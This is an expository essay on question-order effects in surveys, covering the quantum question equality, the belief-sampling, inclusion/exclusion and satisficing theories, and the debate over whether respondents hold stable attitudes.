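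In March 1995, Gallup asked the same questions about two Republican leaders, Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, and found a contrast effect. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, give the results for people who answered yes or no to both questions. The share saying yes for Gingrich fell from 48% when he came first to 41% when he came second, while Dole's rose from 69% to 71%, so the gap grew from 21 points to 31. Moore, who published both comparisons in 2002, thought Clinton and Gore moved together because people saw them as similar. That sounds right for a president and his vice president, but Gingrich and Dole also belonged to the same party, so it isn't obvious beforehand that their ratings would move apart.

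In two more of Moore's polls, coming second shifted the answers to both questions in the same direction. In one, people were more likely to say that many or almost all white people dislike black people if they had first been asked how many black people dislike white people, and vice versa. In the other, people were less likely to support admitting Pete Rose or Shoeless Joe Jackson to the baseball Hall of Fame if they had first been asked about the other player.

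### Who changes their answer

Smith found what he calls conditional order effects, in which an earlier question's effect depends on how the person answered it, in 8 of 10 experiments. In the General Social Survey, for example, people reported being happier in general if they had just answered a question about their marriage, and the increase was larger among the very happily married. In that group, 56.1% called themselves very happy when the marriage question came first, compared with 47.5% when it came later. For everyone else, the figures were 11.5% and 8.8%.

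Effects can go in opposite directions for different people. Six statements expressing alienation, such as that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, lowered overall confidence in major companies when they came first. Among people who agreed with three of the statements, 10.1% had a great deal of confidence when asked after the statements, compared with 33.0% when asked before. Among people who agreed with none, the figures were 51.5% after and 40.0% before. The groups are small (40 to 94 people), but if the pattern is real, some of the shifts cancel out in the total.

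Smith had expected the largest shifts among the most alienated people and was surprised to find them among those with middling scores. He suspected that this middle group contained many people with no real view, whose near-random answers were easier to sway. His checks provided little support for this. The middle group on a similar scale about government spending contained more non-voters (32.8%, against 22.3% overall), but the middle group on alienation did not.

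Sorting people by their answer to the other question can mislead when the order changes that answer too. In the reporters experiment, 74 people refused the Communist reporters when that question came first and 40 when it came second. These two groups probably differ in other ways, so comparing them mixes the effect of the order with the effect of who is in each group.

PRRI's accidental repeat avoids that problem because the same people answered both times. It also shows that one earlier question can change answers substantially. In the first block, about LGBTQ rights, the share who favoured letting businesses refuse gay and lesbian customers was between 37% and 42% for almost every opening question, but only 27% when the block opened with a question about which bathrooms transgender people should use. Greenberg and colleagues do not explain why that question lowered support so much.

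The estimated probability that a person would give inconsistent answers in the two blocks was 41% when the item opened the first block and 25% when it came last. The researchers suggest that people had got used to the kind of question by then. Another possible explanation is that people who heard the item late had already been thinking about discrimination, so the second block gave them less that was new. Education, age, party and the other personal characteristics tested did not predict who would be inconsistent.

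### How common order effects are

Researchers disagree about how common order effects are, partly because they have used different kinds of evidence. In experiments on welfare and on aid to rebels in Nicaragua, Tourangeau and colleagues found order effects easily and concluded that the literature made them look rarer than they are. Schuman and Presser thought they were neither pervasive nor rare. In a 1971 Detroit survey, they had checked 113 attitude questions that happened to follow different material in different versions of the questionnaire. Eight questions showed significant differences, compared with about six expected by chance alone, and they judged three of the eight differences to be real.

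Smith (1988), in *Context Effects in the General Social Survey*, ran a larger search of the same kind. The survey had begun giving each random third of its sample a different version, so the questions that came before many items varied between versions. Among more than 500 variables, Smith identified 11 or 12 probable effects, averaging 7.5 points. The largest was an 11-point drop in the share of people who said most people can be trusted, when that question came after questions about crime.

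Together, the two searches suggest that unplanned order effects occur in about one question in every 40 to 60. Smith considers this an underestimate. Order effects are most likely between closely related questions, but the survey kept its seven abortion questions, like other sets, together in a fixed order, so the search could not detect effects within them. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to pairs like the Clinton and Gore questions, where one question directly follows another on the same subject.

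Very general questions seem especially prone to order effects. Someone asked whether people are generally helpful could draw on a lifetime of memories, but will use the ones that come to mind. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* gives the example of a December 2008 poll in which 78% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, but 88% did right after a question about George W. Bush's performance as president. Vague words also make order effects more likely. Smith suspects that "church" meant a local congregation to some people and a whole denomination to others, depending on what they had just discussed. Questions about age or marital status seem almost immune, and a broad question may be too if the person has already settled on an answer. Many people, for example, can name their favourite food without reviewing everything they have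 eaten.

It is less clear whether placing unrelated questions between related ones weakens order effects. In several experiments, well-known order effects remained almost as strong after many unrelated questions. Tourangeau and colleagues combined the available studies and concluded that the questions in between do weaken the effects. Smith thinks the experiments that found no weakening may have tested unusually strong effects.

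### The quantum question equality

None of this allows anyone to predict, for a new pair of questions, whether the answers will move together or apart. But the psychologist Jerome Busemeyer and the communication researcher Zheng Wang found that the shifts follow a surprising rule. Suppose one random half of a sample answers question A and then B, and the other half answers B and then A. Write p(AyBn) for the probability of saying yes to A and then no to B in the first half, p(BnAy) for the probability of saying no to B and then yes to A in the second half, and so on. The quantum question equality, or QQ equality, is

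p(AyBn) + p(AnBy) = p(ByAn) + p(BnAy)

The left side is the probability that a person's two answers differ when A comes first, and the right side is that probability when B comes first. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) gives an equivalent version, in which the probability of two matching answers is the same in both orders. Under this rule, the number of people who say yes to each question can change a lot with the order, as long as the share of people whose two answers differ stays the same.

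The Clinton and Gore poll fits it closely:

| Answers | Clinton first (447 people) | Gore first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.4899 | 0.5625 |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 0.0447 | 0.0255 |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 0.1767 | 0.1991 |
| No to both | 0.2886 | 0.2130 |
| Different answers (the two middle rows added) | 0.221 | 0.225 |

These proportions imply ratings of 53% and 59% for Clinton and 76% and 67% for Gore, which are higher than Moore's percentages above. Wang and Busemeyer counted only people who answered yes or no to both questions (447 of 509 in one half and 432 of 494 in the other), while Moore apparently included people without an opinion in the total. The equality also holds when everyone is counted, with people who gave different answers to the two questions making up 19.4% of one half and 19.6% of the other.

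Wang and Busemeyer derived the rule from the mathematics of quantum measurement rather than from polls. In quantum physics, the order of two measurements can affect the results. In their model, an arrow of length one represents a person's beliefs. Each question has a yes axis and a no axis at right angles, and the axes for Gore are rotated relative to those for Clinton. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's axis. After the person answers, the arrow lies along the axis for that answer, and the probabilities for the next question are calculated from this new position.

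In the example, the Clinton and Gore axes are 45 degrees apart. The arrow gives Clinton a 70% chance of a yes if he comes first, and Gore a 96% chance if he does. After either answer to the first question, the arrow is halfway between the yes and no axes of the second question, so the chance of a yes to it is 50%. The probability that the two answers differ is also 50% in both orders, because it depends only on the angle between the axes.

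The equality holds with any number of dimensions. Let A and B be the operations that project the arrow onto "yes" for each question, and let I be the operation that leaves the arrow unchanged. The probability of matching answers when A comes first depends on ABA + (I − A)(I − B)(I − A). Because projecting twice is the same as projecting once, this expands to I − A − B + AB + BA. Swapping A and B leaves this expression unchanged, so the probability of matching answers must be the same in both orders. The derivation assumes that nothing except answering the first question changes the person's state before the second.

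### Testing the equality

Wang and Busemeyer first tested the prediction on Moore's four polls and two laboratory experiments of their own. Each percentage below is the share of people whose two answers differed.

| Questions | People | Different answers, one order | Different answers, other order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton and Gore | 879 | 22.1% | 22.5% |
| Gingrich and Dole | 814 | 40.3% | 40.6% |
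| Racial hostility, Gallup | 945 | 17.9% | 19.8% |
| Rose and Jackson | 968 | 34.2% | 19.1% |
| Racial hostility, laboratory | 224 | 35.3% | 27.8% |
| Affirmative action for minorities and for women, laboratory | 224 | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Only the result for the baseball players departs significantly from the rule. The two laboratory results count as agreeing with it, but they are weak support because they come from so few people that even a difference of 7.6 points could be chance.

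In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) then tested the equality on a much larger collection of 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants, and on two laboratory experiments. The equality implies that if one kind of mixed answer becomes more common in one order, the other kind must become less common by the same amount. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) plot these two changes against each other for the 70 surveys. The points should fall on a line through zero with a slope of −1, and they lie close to it, with a correlation of −0.82. The correlation alone would fit other slopes too, but the prediction had no numbers that could be adjusted to fit the data, which is rare in psychology.

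Wang and Busemeyer say their model predicts that the equality fails for Rose and Jackson. Gallup had told people about each player's gambling scandal just before asking about him, so something other than the first answer changed their state of mind before the second question. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that the background could just as well count as part of each question, in which case nothing would come between the questions and the equality should hold. A second exception fits Wang and Busemeyer's explanation better. According to the science news service Inside Science, the equality also failed in a survey that had a third question between the two.

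### Does the rule require a quantum explanation?

Busemeyer and Wang use quantum mathematics to describe judgments, but do not claim that the brain is a quantum computer. They accept that order effects have other explanations, but say that classical models cannot explain the equality in a principled way. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, a 2026 paper, still treats the equality as a sign of quantum-like structure in judgment.

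*On the Foundations of the Brussels Operational-Realistic Approach to Cognition* (2015) points out that a standard quantum model must obey the equality, so a violation would count against such a model. Other models might obey it too, so data that satisfy the equality don't show that a quantum model is correct.

Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that a simple classical one does. (Kang's aim was to use the equality to check language models.) Suppose that with probability *r* a person repeats their first answer, and otherwise answers the second question as they would have if it had come first. Let *a* and *b* be the shares who say yes to A and B in first place. Two answers can then disagree only when the person does not repeat, so the probability of different answers is

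(1 − *r*) × [*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*]

Swapping *a* and *b* gives the same number, so the equality holds exactly, whatever their values. There is still an order effect, because support for B changes by *r*(*a* − *b*) when B comes second, which moves it towards support for A. The same repetition could explain the results for unions and businesses.

We can use the formula to test whether repetition explains the Clinton and Gore poll. For about 22% of people to answer the two questions differently, slightly more than half would have to be repeating their first answer. Clinton's rating should then have risen by 12 points when the question about him was asked second, and Gore's should have fallen by 12. Clinton's actually rose by 5 and Gore's fell by 9. The model does worse with Gingrich and Dole. Repetition can only bring two ratings closer together, but theirs moved apart, even though the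 equality held almost perfectly in their poll.

The larger collection of data confirms that repetition is not the general explanation for order effects. Kang reports that Wang and colleagues had already tested a repetition model in the supplement to their 2014 paper. The model predicts larger order effects when the two questions start further apart in support, but in the human data the predicted and observed effects had a correlation of only 0.04.

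Kang's proof shows that the equality is not unique to quantum models. The human data rule out one classical alternative but not the others. For instance, models in which people start from their first answer and adjust also satisfy the equality, but only if the first question biases the second equally in both orders. A classical theorist would have to explain why the two biases should be equal. The best argument for the quantum model is that the equality follows from its basic assumptions.

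Kang also shows that classical repetition would break the equality if people repeat a yes more readily than a no, as agreement bias might lead them to do, and the two questions start with different levels of support. A mixed sample, however, satisfies the equality if each type of person in it does, as long as both halves of the sample contain the types in the same proportions. Random assignment roughly ensures this.

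### Problems for the quantum model

The simplest quantum model, with a single axis for each answer, does not fit the poll that Wang and Busemeyer use to illustrate it. In that model, the second answer must be equally likely to differ from the first whether the first was yes or no. Among people who were asked about Clinton first, 8% of those who called him honest gave a different answer about Gore, compared with 38% of those who did not. Fitting these data therefore requires a model with more dimensions. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) derives further equations that the simplest model must satisfy, and gives an example of data that satisfy the QQ equality but violate these equations.

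If people's answers broke the equality, that would count against only the standard quantum model. *Quantum-like modeling of the order effect in decision making* (2018) shows that the equality can fail in a quantum model that uses a more general type of measurement.

A more basic objection concerns people who answer the same question twice. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, point out that for many questions, people are expected to give the same answer again even if they have answered something else in between. Standard quantum theory can represent such stable answers, and it can represent order effects, but it cannot represent both for the same questions. If the Gore question moves the arrow off the Clinton axes, a second question about Clinton should sometimes get a different answer from the first. (Busemeyer is one of the paper's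 four authors.)

Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, asked 325 participants about one issue, then another, then the first again, for 12 sets of issues that had shown order effects before. They report that the results supported the quantum prediction that the question in between makes the repeated answer less certain. This answers the objection to quantum models for these issues, but it does not settle which theory is right, because a classical model in which the second question brings new considerations to mind would also predict that some people change their answer.

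*Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2015) gives another of the proponents' arguments, that a survey question often creates an opinion and that order effects should fade as people get used to thinking about two issues together. It cites two field experiments from the 1988 and 1992 US presidential elections, in which order effects on opinions about issues shrank as the election approached. Smith's account also predicts this, because people who have already made up their minds do not need to search their memories.

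### Direct influence may be enough

In quantum physics, the results of a measurement can depend on which other measurements are made with it, in a way that no ordinary influence explains. Physicists call this contextuality. Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues (2018) ask in *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* whether people's answers show something similar. They use Contextuality-by-Default, a theory that relies only on classical probability.

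The theory uses separate random variables for the answer to the Gore question when it is asked first and when it is asked second. A direct influence changes the distribution of an answer, as when fewer people call Gore honest after the Clinton question. The two Gore answers must then differ to some extent, and the theory gives the smallest difference consistent with the change in the totals. It does the same for Clinton. True contextuality exists only if the observed pairs of answers require larger differences than these minimums.

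For two yes/no questions asked in two orders, Kang reduces the test to a simple comparison of two numbers. The first is the difference between the orders in the share of people who give mixed answers, one yes and one no. The second is the sum of the shifts in the two yes totals. Both ignore signs, and there is true contextuality only if the first number is larger. For example, if half of the people say yes to each question in both orders, but everyone gives matching answers in one order and opposite answers in the other, the share of mixed answers goes from 0% to 100% while the yes totals stay the same. No direct influence on the totals could account for that change.

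The actual polls do not show this pattern. For Clinton and Gore, the difference in mixed answers is 0.3 points, while the totals shift by 14.8 points altogether. Any pair of questions that satisfies the QQ equality exactly cannot show true contextuality, because its difference in mixed answers is zero. Basieva and colleagues report that none of the many question pairs in Wang and Busemeyer's data shows it. They did find it in their own experiments, which used a different design, so this result was not inevitable.

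To describe the data, it is therefore enough to assume that each answer depends on its own question and that the first question also influences the second answer. Kang adds that passing the test shows only that this direct influence would be enough, not that it occurred. Direct influence would be enough even for Rose and Jackson, where the share of mixed answers differs by 15.1 points and the totals shift by 25.0.

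## How people put an answer together

A question about Clinton can influence an answer about Gore in several ways, because answering takes several steps. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) distinguish four in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*. The respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings from memory, combines them into a judgment, and reports it by choosing one of the available answers.

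### Context at each stage

Schuman and Presser asked about several obscure laws, including the Monetary Control Bill. Among the minority who gave an opinion, people worried about inflation tended to favour the bill, apparently because they thought it was an anti-inflation measure. Tourangeau and Rasinski encouraged this interpretation by asking several questions about inflation immediately beforehand. Support was 27.5%, compared with 12.5% after unrelated questions. With another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the wording made the issue clear.

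Most people understand a question about legal abortion, but they don't recall everything they believe about it before they answer. In another of Tourangeau and Rasinski's experiments, people who had answered four questions about women's rights supported legal abortion more than people who had answered four questions about traditional values. Tourangeau and Rasinski attribute the difference to priming, in which thinking about one idea makes related ideas easier to recall for a while. Priming should affect only people who could go either way, because committed supporters recall reasons for legal abortion without help and committed opponents have no such reasons to recall.

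At the judgment stage, an earlier question can supply a rule, such as the norm of even-handedness in the reporters experiment. It can also supply a standard of comparison. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe a study in which people recalled good or bad events and then rated their present lives. Those who had recalled good events rated themselves less happy, presumably because the present looked worse by comparison. When people recalled the events in vivid detail, the effect reversed, apparently because the memories changed their mood.

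People may also edit a judgment before they report it. Someone with moderate pro-choice views who has just given several pro-choice answers may oppose abortion in the next case to avoid looking partisan. Someone who cares more about the issue may instead try to look consistent.

It is often hard to tell which stage produces an effect. In 1986, a New York Times poll found that 37% of black Americans approved of President Reagan, and a Washington Post poll soon afterwards found 23%. The Post had used black interviewers, who introduced the survey as a study of black Americans' attitudes. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) suggests that this made respondents give more weight to considerations related to race, which would be an effect on retrieval or judgment. But some respondents may have softened their criticism of Reagan for the Times's interviewers, which would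 be an effect on reporting.

The four stages are more useful for explaining context effects than for predicting them, because an earlier question can push an answer in either direction at every stage. Tourangeau and Rasinski admit that they cannot say exactly when people will accept a belief primed by an earlier question and when they will reject it.

### Drawing a sample of considerations

Tourangeau and Rasinski compare retrieval to taking a sample of one's beliefs, in which those easiest to recall are overrepresented. Zaller and Feldman build a simpler theory on this belief-sampling idea. They call any reason for favouring one side of an issue a consideration. They assume that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues, and that chance decides which come to mind, although recently used ones are more likely to. They also assume that people answer by averaging the considerations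 that have come to mind, which makes the answer a constructed response, put together when the question is asked.

Suppose a woman holds ten considerations about a policy, six for it and four against. She draws three at random and answers with the majority. Of the 120 possible sets of three, 20 contain three considerations in favour and 60 contain two, so she answers "for" 80 times out of 120, or 67% of the time. If an interviewer asks her again and she makes a fresh draw, her two answers agree 56% of the time, because the chance that both are "for" is 67% × 67% and the chance that both are "against" is 33% × 33%.

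Now suppose an earlier question guarantees that one of the three considerations is an opposing one. She will answer "for" only if the other two both favour the policy. Those two are drawn from the remaining nine, six of which favour it, so 15 of the 36 possible pairs lead her to answer "for". She now gives that answer 42% of the time, although her beliefs haven't changed.

Changing the numbers shows what else the theory predicts:

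| Considerations held | Number recalled | Answers "for" | Two askings agree | Answers "for" after the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for, 4 against | 3 | 67% | 56% | 42% |
| 6 for, 4 against | 7 | 83% | 72% | 76% |
| 8 for, 2 against | 3 | 93% | 88% | 78% |
| 9 for, 1 against | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

People with one-sided considerations should give more stable answers and be harder to sway. So should people who recall more before they answer.

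Zaller and Feldman tested the prediction about one-sidedness with a 1987 survey in which interviewers asked the same people twice, a month apart, about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. One group answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. Of those whose remarks over the two interviews were evenly divided, 50% to 59% gave the same answer both times, depending on the issue, compared with 87% to 96% of those whose remarks all favoured one side. These figures are close to the 50% and 100% that the theory predicts, but the evenly divided groups contained only 7 to 11 people. People may also have picked remarks that justified the answer they had just given. The pattern was weaker in a second group, who talked about the issue before answering. Zaller and Feldman attribute this mainly to mistakes in classifying the remarks.

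One respondent, a teacher, wanted more government spending in the first interview because of a crisis in education. A month later, the teacher wanted cuts because the government was too big, and did not mention education. This seems to have been typical. Conflict among people's remarks within a single interview barely predicted whether their answers would change, and the conflict usually appeared only when Zaller and Feldman compared the two interviews. That suggests considerations come to mind in clusters, with one way of seeing the issue blocking out the other. Someone who recalls three closely linked thoughts is in effect drawing only one consideration. In the example, a person who drew one consideration per interview would answer "for" 60% of the time and give the same answer in both interviews 52% of the time, so clustering makes answers less stable.

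There is also good evidence that mixed beliefs make people easier to sway. In *Carryover effects in attitude surveys*, Tourangeau and colleagues asked 1,174 people about six issues, each after either related or unrelated questions. The related questions had larger effects on people who said their beliefs about the issue were both mixed and important to them, so context can also sway people who care about an issue. Zaller and Feldman report that the shifts in these groups ranged from 4 points on abortion to 36 on defence spending, averaging 19, and that other people were not affected at all.

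Experiments have given conflicting results on whether related questions have more effect immediately before the target question or scattered through the questionnaire. Tourangeau and Rasinski found that the effects on answers about abortion and welfare were clearest when the related questions were scattered. A block of questions about the government's duty to provide services such as hospitals and roads even lowered support for welfare spending. They concluded that people discount a belief when the questionnaire has obviously put it in their minds. But in a later experiment, reported in *Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement*, related questions changed the answers on three of four issues, most strongly when they were in a block immediately before the target.

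Zaller and Feldman expected people who talked before answering to recall more and so give more stable answers. Their answers were no more stable, and among less politically aware people they were less stable. The comparison is flawed because only the other group could say that the issue didn't interest them, which removed many people with weak views from that group. However, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues had also found that explaining the reasons for an attitude makes people's reports of it less reliable. They argue that explaining brings too many reasons and too few feelings to mind, so people draw on a larger but less representative sample of their thoughts and feelings.

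There is limited evidence that people give more stable answers when a questionnaire brings the same considerations to mind each time. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, found only modest support for this idea when comparing questions that framed an issue with versions that didn't. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, tested it more directly. They typically asked people to choose between two hypothetical candidates, then gave them the same choice again a few questions later. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% switched, and asking the same priming question before both choices made almost no difference.

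Jenke and King conclude that priming by different considerations is not a major cause of instability. Their result is good evidence that most switches don't come from changes in the preceding question, but it doesn't rule out random draws of considerations as a cause. If the woman in the example gets the reminder both times, her answers agree 51% of the time, compared with 56% without it. This is because she still draws the other two considerations at random, and the reminder makes her two possible answers closer to equally likely.

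### Assimilation or contrast

In the simple sampling model, a reminder can only pull an answer towards the consideration it brings to mind, so the model cannot explain contrast, where the answer moves away. Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless's inclusion/exclusion model covers both directions. They argue that people judge something by forming a mental picture of it and of a standard to compare it with. When an earlier question brings information to mind, people may include it in their picture of the thing they are judging, which moves the answer towards it. If they exclude it, the answer moves away, because the picture loses that information and because they may also use it as the standard.

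The model predicts, unusually, that one reminder can have opposite effects on two closely related questions. Schwarz and Bless tested this in a German study published in 1992. People who had thought about politicians involved in a scandal rated politicians in general as less trustworthy, but rated particular uninvolved politicians as more trustworthy. A disgraced politician is an example of politicians in general, so people include him when they judge the group. He can't be part of another individual, so people judging another politician use him as a low standard of comparison.

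It is hard to predict what people will include. The model can explain why ratings of Gingrich and Dole moved apart, because one politician is not part of the other. But the same is true of Clinton and Gore, and their ratings moved together. The Scandinavian results on abortion are also a problem for the model.

According to the model, people should also exclude information they consider irrelevant. In a 1983 study, Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny or rainy days. People reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days, but not if the interviewer had first asked about the weather, presumably because the question made them realise that the weather was affecting their mood. Lucas and Lawless (2013) examined answers from more than a million Americans and found no consistent relationship between the weather and life satisfaction, so there may be little effect for people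 to correct.

### Marriage and happiness

People also exclude information because of the conversational norm against repetition. The subtraction explanation of the abortion results relies on this norm. *The Science of Asking Questions* (Schaeffer and Presser, 2003) gives the example of someone who rates their marriage and then their life as a whole. Having already described the marriage, they may take the second question to be about the rest of their life.

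Priming predicts the opposite, because the first question brings the marriage to mind and so should make it count for more in the judgment of life as a whole. Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991) tested the two explanations in Germany by measuring the correlation between the two ratings. It was 0.32 when the question about life came first and 0.67 when the question about marriage came first, as priming predicts. But when an introduction announced the two questions together, so that they clearly belonged to the same conversation, the correlation fell to 0.18, which only the conversational explanation predicts.

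It also predicts that people will read a general question as a request for a summary if it follows several specific ones. When people first rated their work, leisure and marriage, the correlation was 0.46 without the joint introduction and 0.48 with it.

Part of this has failed to replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the comparison of the two orders with thousands of people, with relationship satisfaction as the specific question. The correlation was slightly lower when the specific question came first, the reverse of the original result. This casts doubt on the priming effect, but the project did not test the joint introduction.

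The effect on average happiness has been unreliable too. Tourangeau and Rasinski cite a survey in which fewer people called themselves very happy overall after a question about their marriage. That would make sense if most marriages were happy and people left them out when judging their overall happiness. But the effect did not always recur, and in the General Social Survey people reported more happiness after the marriage question. Tourangeau and Rasinski suggest that people may sometimes have heard several specific questions first and taken the general one as a summary.

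### Settling for an acceptable answer

The theories so far assume that people make some effort to answer. Krosnick's theory of satisficing describes people who avoid that effort. They may carry out the four stages carelessly and take the first acceptable answer, or skip retrieval and judgment and pick something that looks reasonable. Krosnick expects this to happen more often when a question is difficult, and when the respondent finds the thinking it requires hard or has little motivation.

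This implies that the order of the answer options should affect which ones people choose, even though the order has nothing to do with their beliefs. People who read a list should favour the early options, because they consider those first and stop when one seems good enough. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, people should favour the last ones, which are still in their minds when the interviewer finishes. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) tested the prediction about reading with a printed list of 13 qualities that a child might have. People chose qualities more often when they came early in the list, and the effect was concentrated among people with less education and smaller vocabularies.

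Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, used 548 experiments from Gallup's telephone surveys to test whether the order of two options affects people's answers when the question is read aloud. Most of the effects they found favoured the option heard last. The effects were most common for questions that were hard to understand, especially among the least educated people.

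Satisficing explains the effects of earlier questions less well. If those effects came from a lack of effort or ability, they should be stronger among less educated people, but Stark and colleagues did not find this. Strong attitudes don't generally protect people from such effects either. Krosnick and Schuman ran 27 experiments to see whether people with intense, important or certain attitudes were less affected by changes in form, wording and context. Zaller and Feldman cite the results as evidence that such changes affect all kinds of respondents.

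Jenke and King estimated how much instability comes from haste by randomly limiting how long people had to choose between the two candidates. With two seconds, about half switched when the choice came up again, as would happen by chance. Two seconds is hardly enough to read the question, so this is an extreme case of low effort. With six seconds, 26% switched. In their other surveys, which had no time limit, instability levelled off at about 22% once people spent ten seconds or more, so haste doesn't explain all of it.

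### Stored attitudes and response times

The psychologist Russell Fazio sees an attitude as a link in memory between an object and an overall evaluation of it. If the link is strong, encountering the object brings the evaluation to mind without any search for considerations. In experiments by Fazio and colleagues (1986), people saw the name of an object and then decided as quickly as possible whether an adjective was positive or negative. They were faster when the adjective matched their view of the object, but only for objects they could evaluate quickly when asked directly. Bargh and colleagues (1992) confirmed that evaluations come to mind automatically, but found that this also happened with objects people were slower to evaluate.

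These experiments are good evidence that people store evaluations, but answering a survey question usually takes more than a stored evaluation. A person may have an instant reaction to the word "abortion" and still have to work out whether it should be legal for a married woman who wants no more children. Tourangeau and Rasinski accept that people sometimes retrieve a ready-made evaluation, but think few survey questions match one closely enough for it to serve as the answer.

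If people simply retrieve an old verdict, they may have forgotten the reasons for it, so the considerations they recall now need not agree with it. Some psychologists have found no agreement between the two in judgments of other people, but Zaller and Feldman found a lot in answers about policies. The balance of people's remarks had an average correlation with their answers of 0.70 when they made the remarks after answering, and about 0.40 when they made them before. The lower figure is more trustworthy because those people had no answer to justify yet, though Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the gap to coding errors. Neither correlation proves that the considerations caused the answers.

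Koriat and Adiv (2011), in *The Construction of Attitudinal Judgments*, used response times to test a sampling model similar to the one in the worked example. In their model, a person draws up to seven considerations, stops early if three in a row agree, and answers with the majority. Answers that go against the person's usual view should then take longer, because the considerations behind them tend to be mixed and the person has to draw more of them before stopping.

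In one study, 41 psychology students gave yes/no opinions on issues such as the death penalty, seven times over two days. When a student's answers on an issue varied, they took an average of 2.29 seconds to give their usual answer and 3.49 seconds to give the rarer one. They were also less confident in the rarer answer. But students repeated their first answer 94% of the time, perhaps partly because they remembered it.

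Fazio's theory can also explain the difference in speed. A student might usually retrieve a stored view and, when retrieval fails, construct an answer, which takes longer and sometimes differs. Koriat and Adiv also tried to predict later changes from the first round alone, but the results were less conclusive. First answers that students seldom repeated had taken longer, but the difference was not significant when the comparison left out issues on which a student never changed. Jenke and King consider stored and constructed preferences observationally equivalent. A quick, stable answer could come from a stored evaluation or from considerations that nearly all favor the same answer.

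A person may also construct an answer once and retrieve it afterwards. Students in Koriat and Adiv's study took an average of 2.9 seconds per answer in the first round and 2.0 in the second. Some of the speedup comes from practice with the task, but Tourangeau and Rasinski cite evidence that people tend to reuse a judgment once they have made it. An answer influenced by the preceding question could therefore become the opinion the person remembers and gives the next time.

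## Whether a person has a real answer apart from context

In the 1974 experiment on free speech, 65.8% of Americans said that a person should be allowed to make a speech against churches and religion, and 71.7% said that the person should be allowed "the freedom" to make it. Suppose a woman would answer no to the first wording and yes to the second. A town council that wants to follow her opinion when deciding whether to allow the speech can't act on both answers, so it would need to know which one is really hers.

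Political scientists have argued about a similar problem since the 1960s, but they have mostly studied people who give different answers to an identically worded question at different times.

### A hidden attitude or none at all

The political scientist Philip Converse started the argument in 1964, using a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. People's first answers also predicted their third answers as well as their second. If people had been gradually changing their minds, answers from interviews closer together should have matched better. Converse concluded that some people held firm opinions on each issue and that most of the others answered at random. This model almost perfectly fitted the answers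 to one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of people had a real opinion on it.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, instead blamed vague questions for the inconsistent answers. If everyone has a stable position, but the question and its answer categories are so vague that several answers fit that position, people will give different answers on different days without changing their minds. Achen estimated the size of this error, applied the estimate to Converse's study, and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to it.

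Both models explain why the first interview predicted the third so well, since neither involves gradual change, but they are hard to tell apart. Two hypothetical publics illustrate this. In public A, 36% of people have firm opinions, split evenly between yes and no, and the other 64% toss a coin in every interview. In public B, everyone has a firm opinion, again split evenly, but misreports it 20% of the time.

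| Share giving the same answer in | Public A: some firm, most guessing | Public B: all firm, all error-prone |
|---|---|---|
| Two interviews | 68% | 68% |
| Three interviews | 52% | 52% |
| Four interviews | 44% | 41% |

Every sequence of three answers is equally common in both publics, so a close fit to three interviews is weaker evidence for Converse than it looks. A fourth interview starts to distinguish the two publics. *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) cites analyses of four-interview surveys that favoured Converse's account, or belief sampling, over measurement error.

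The best evidence for Achen's view comes from averaging. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) combined people's answers to several questions on the same broad issue. If each question is vague in its own way, the errors should partly cancel. For example, if the attitude and the error contribute equally to the variance of a single answer, the correlation between interviews is 0.5. Averaging four questions cuts the variance due to error to a quarter, which raises the correlation to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that averaged opinions were much more stable than single answers, and concluded that stable policy views are widespread. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* used a different method to separate the sources of variation in voters' answers, and attributed 76% of the variance to the attitude and 23% to random error.

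But averaging removes random variation whatever its source, as Freeder and colleagues point out. The woman in the last section held six considerations for a policy and four against, and answered with the majority of three drawn at random. If she answered many such questions, her average would settle at about two thirds in favour, even though she had no fixed answer to any of them. A stable average therefore shows that a person leans one way, but not that each of their answers is a true answer plus random error.

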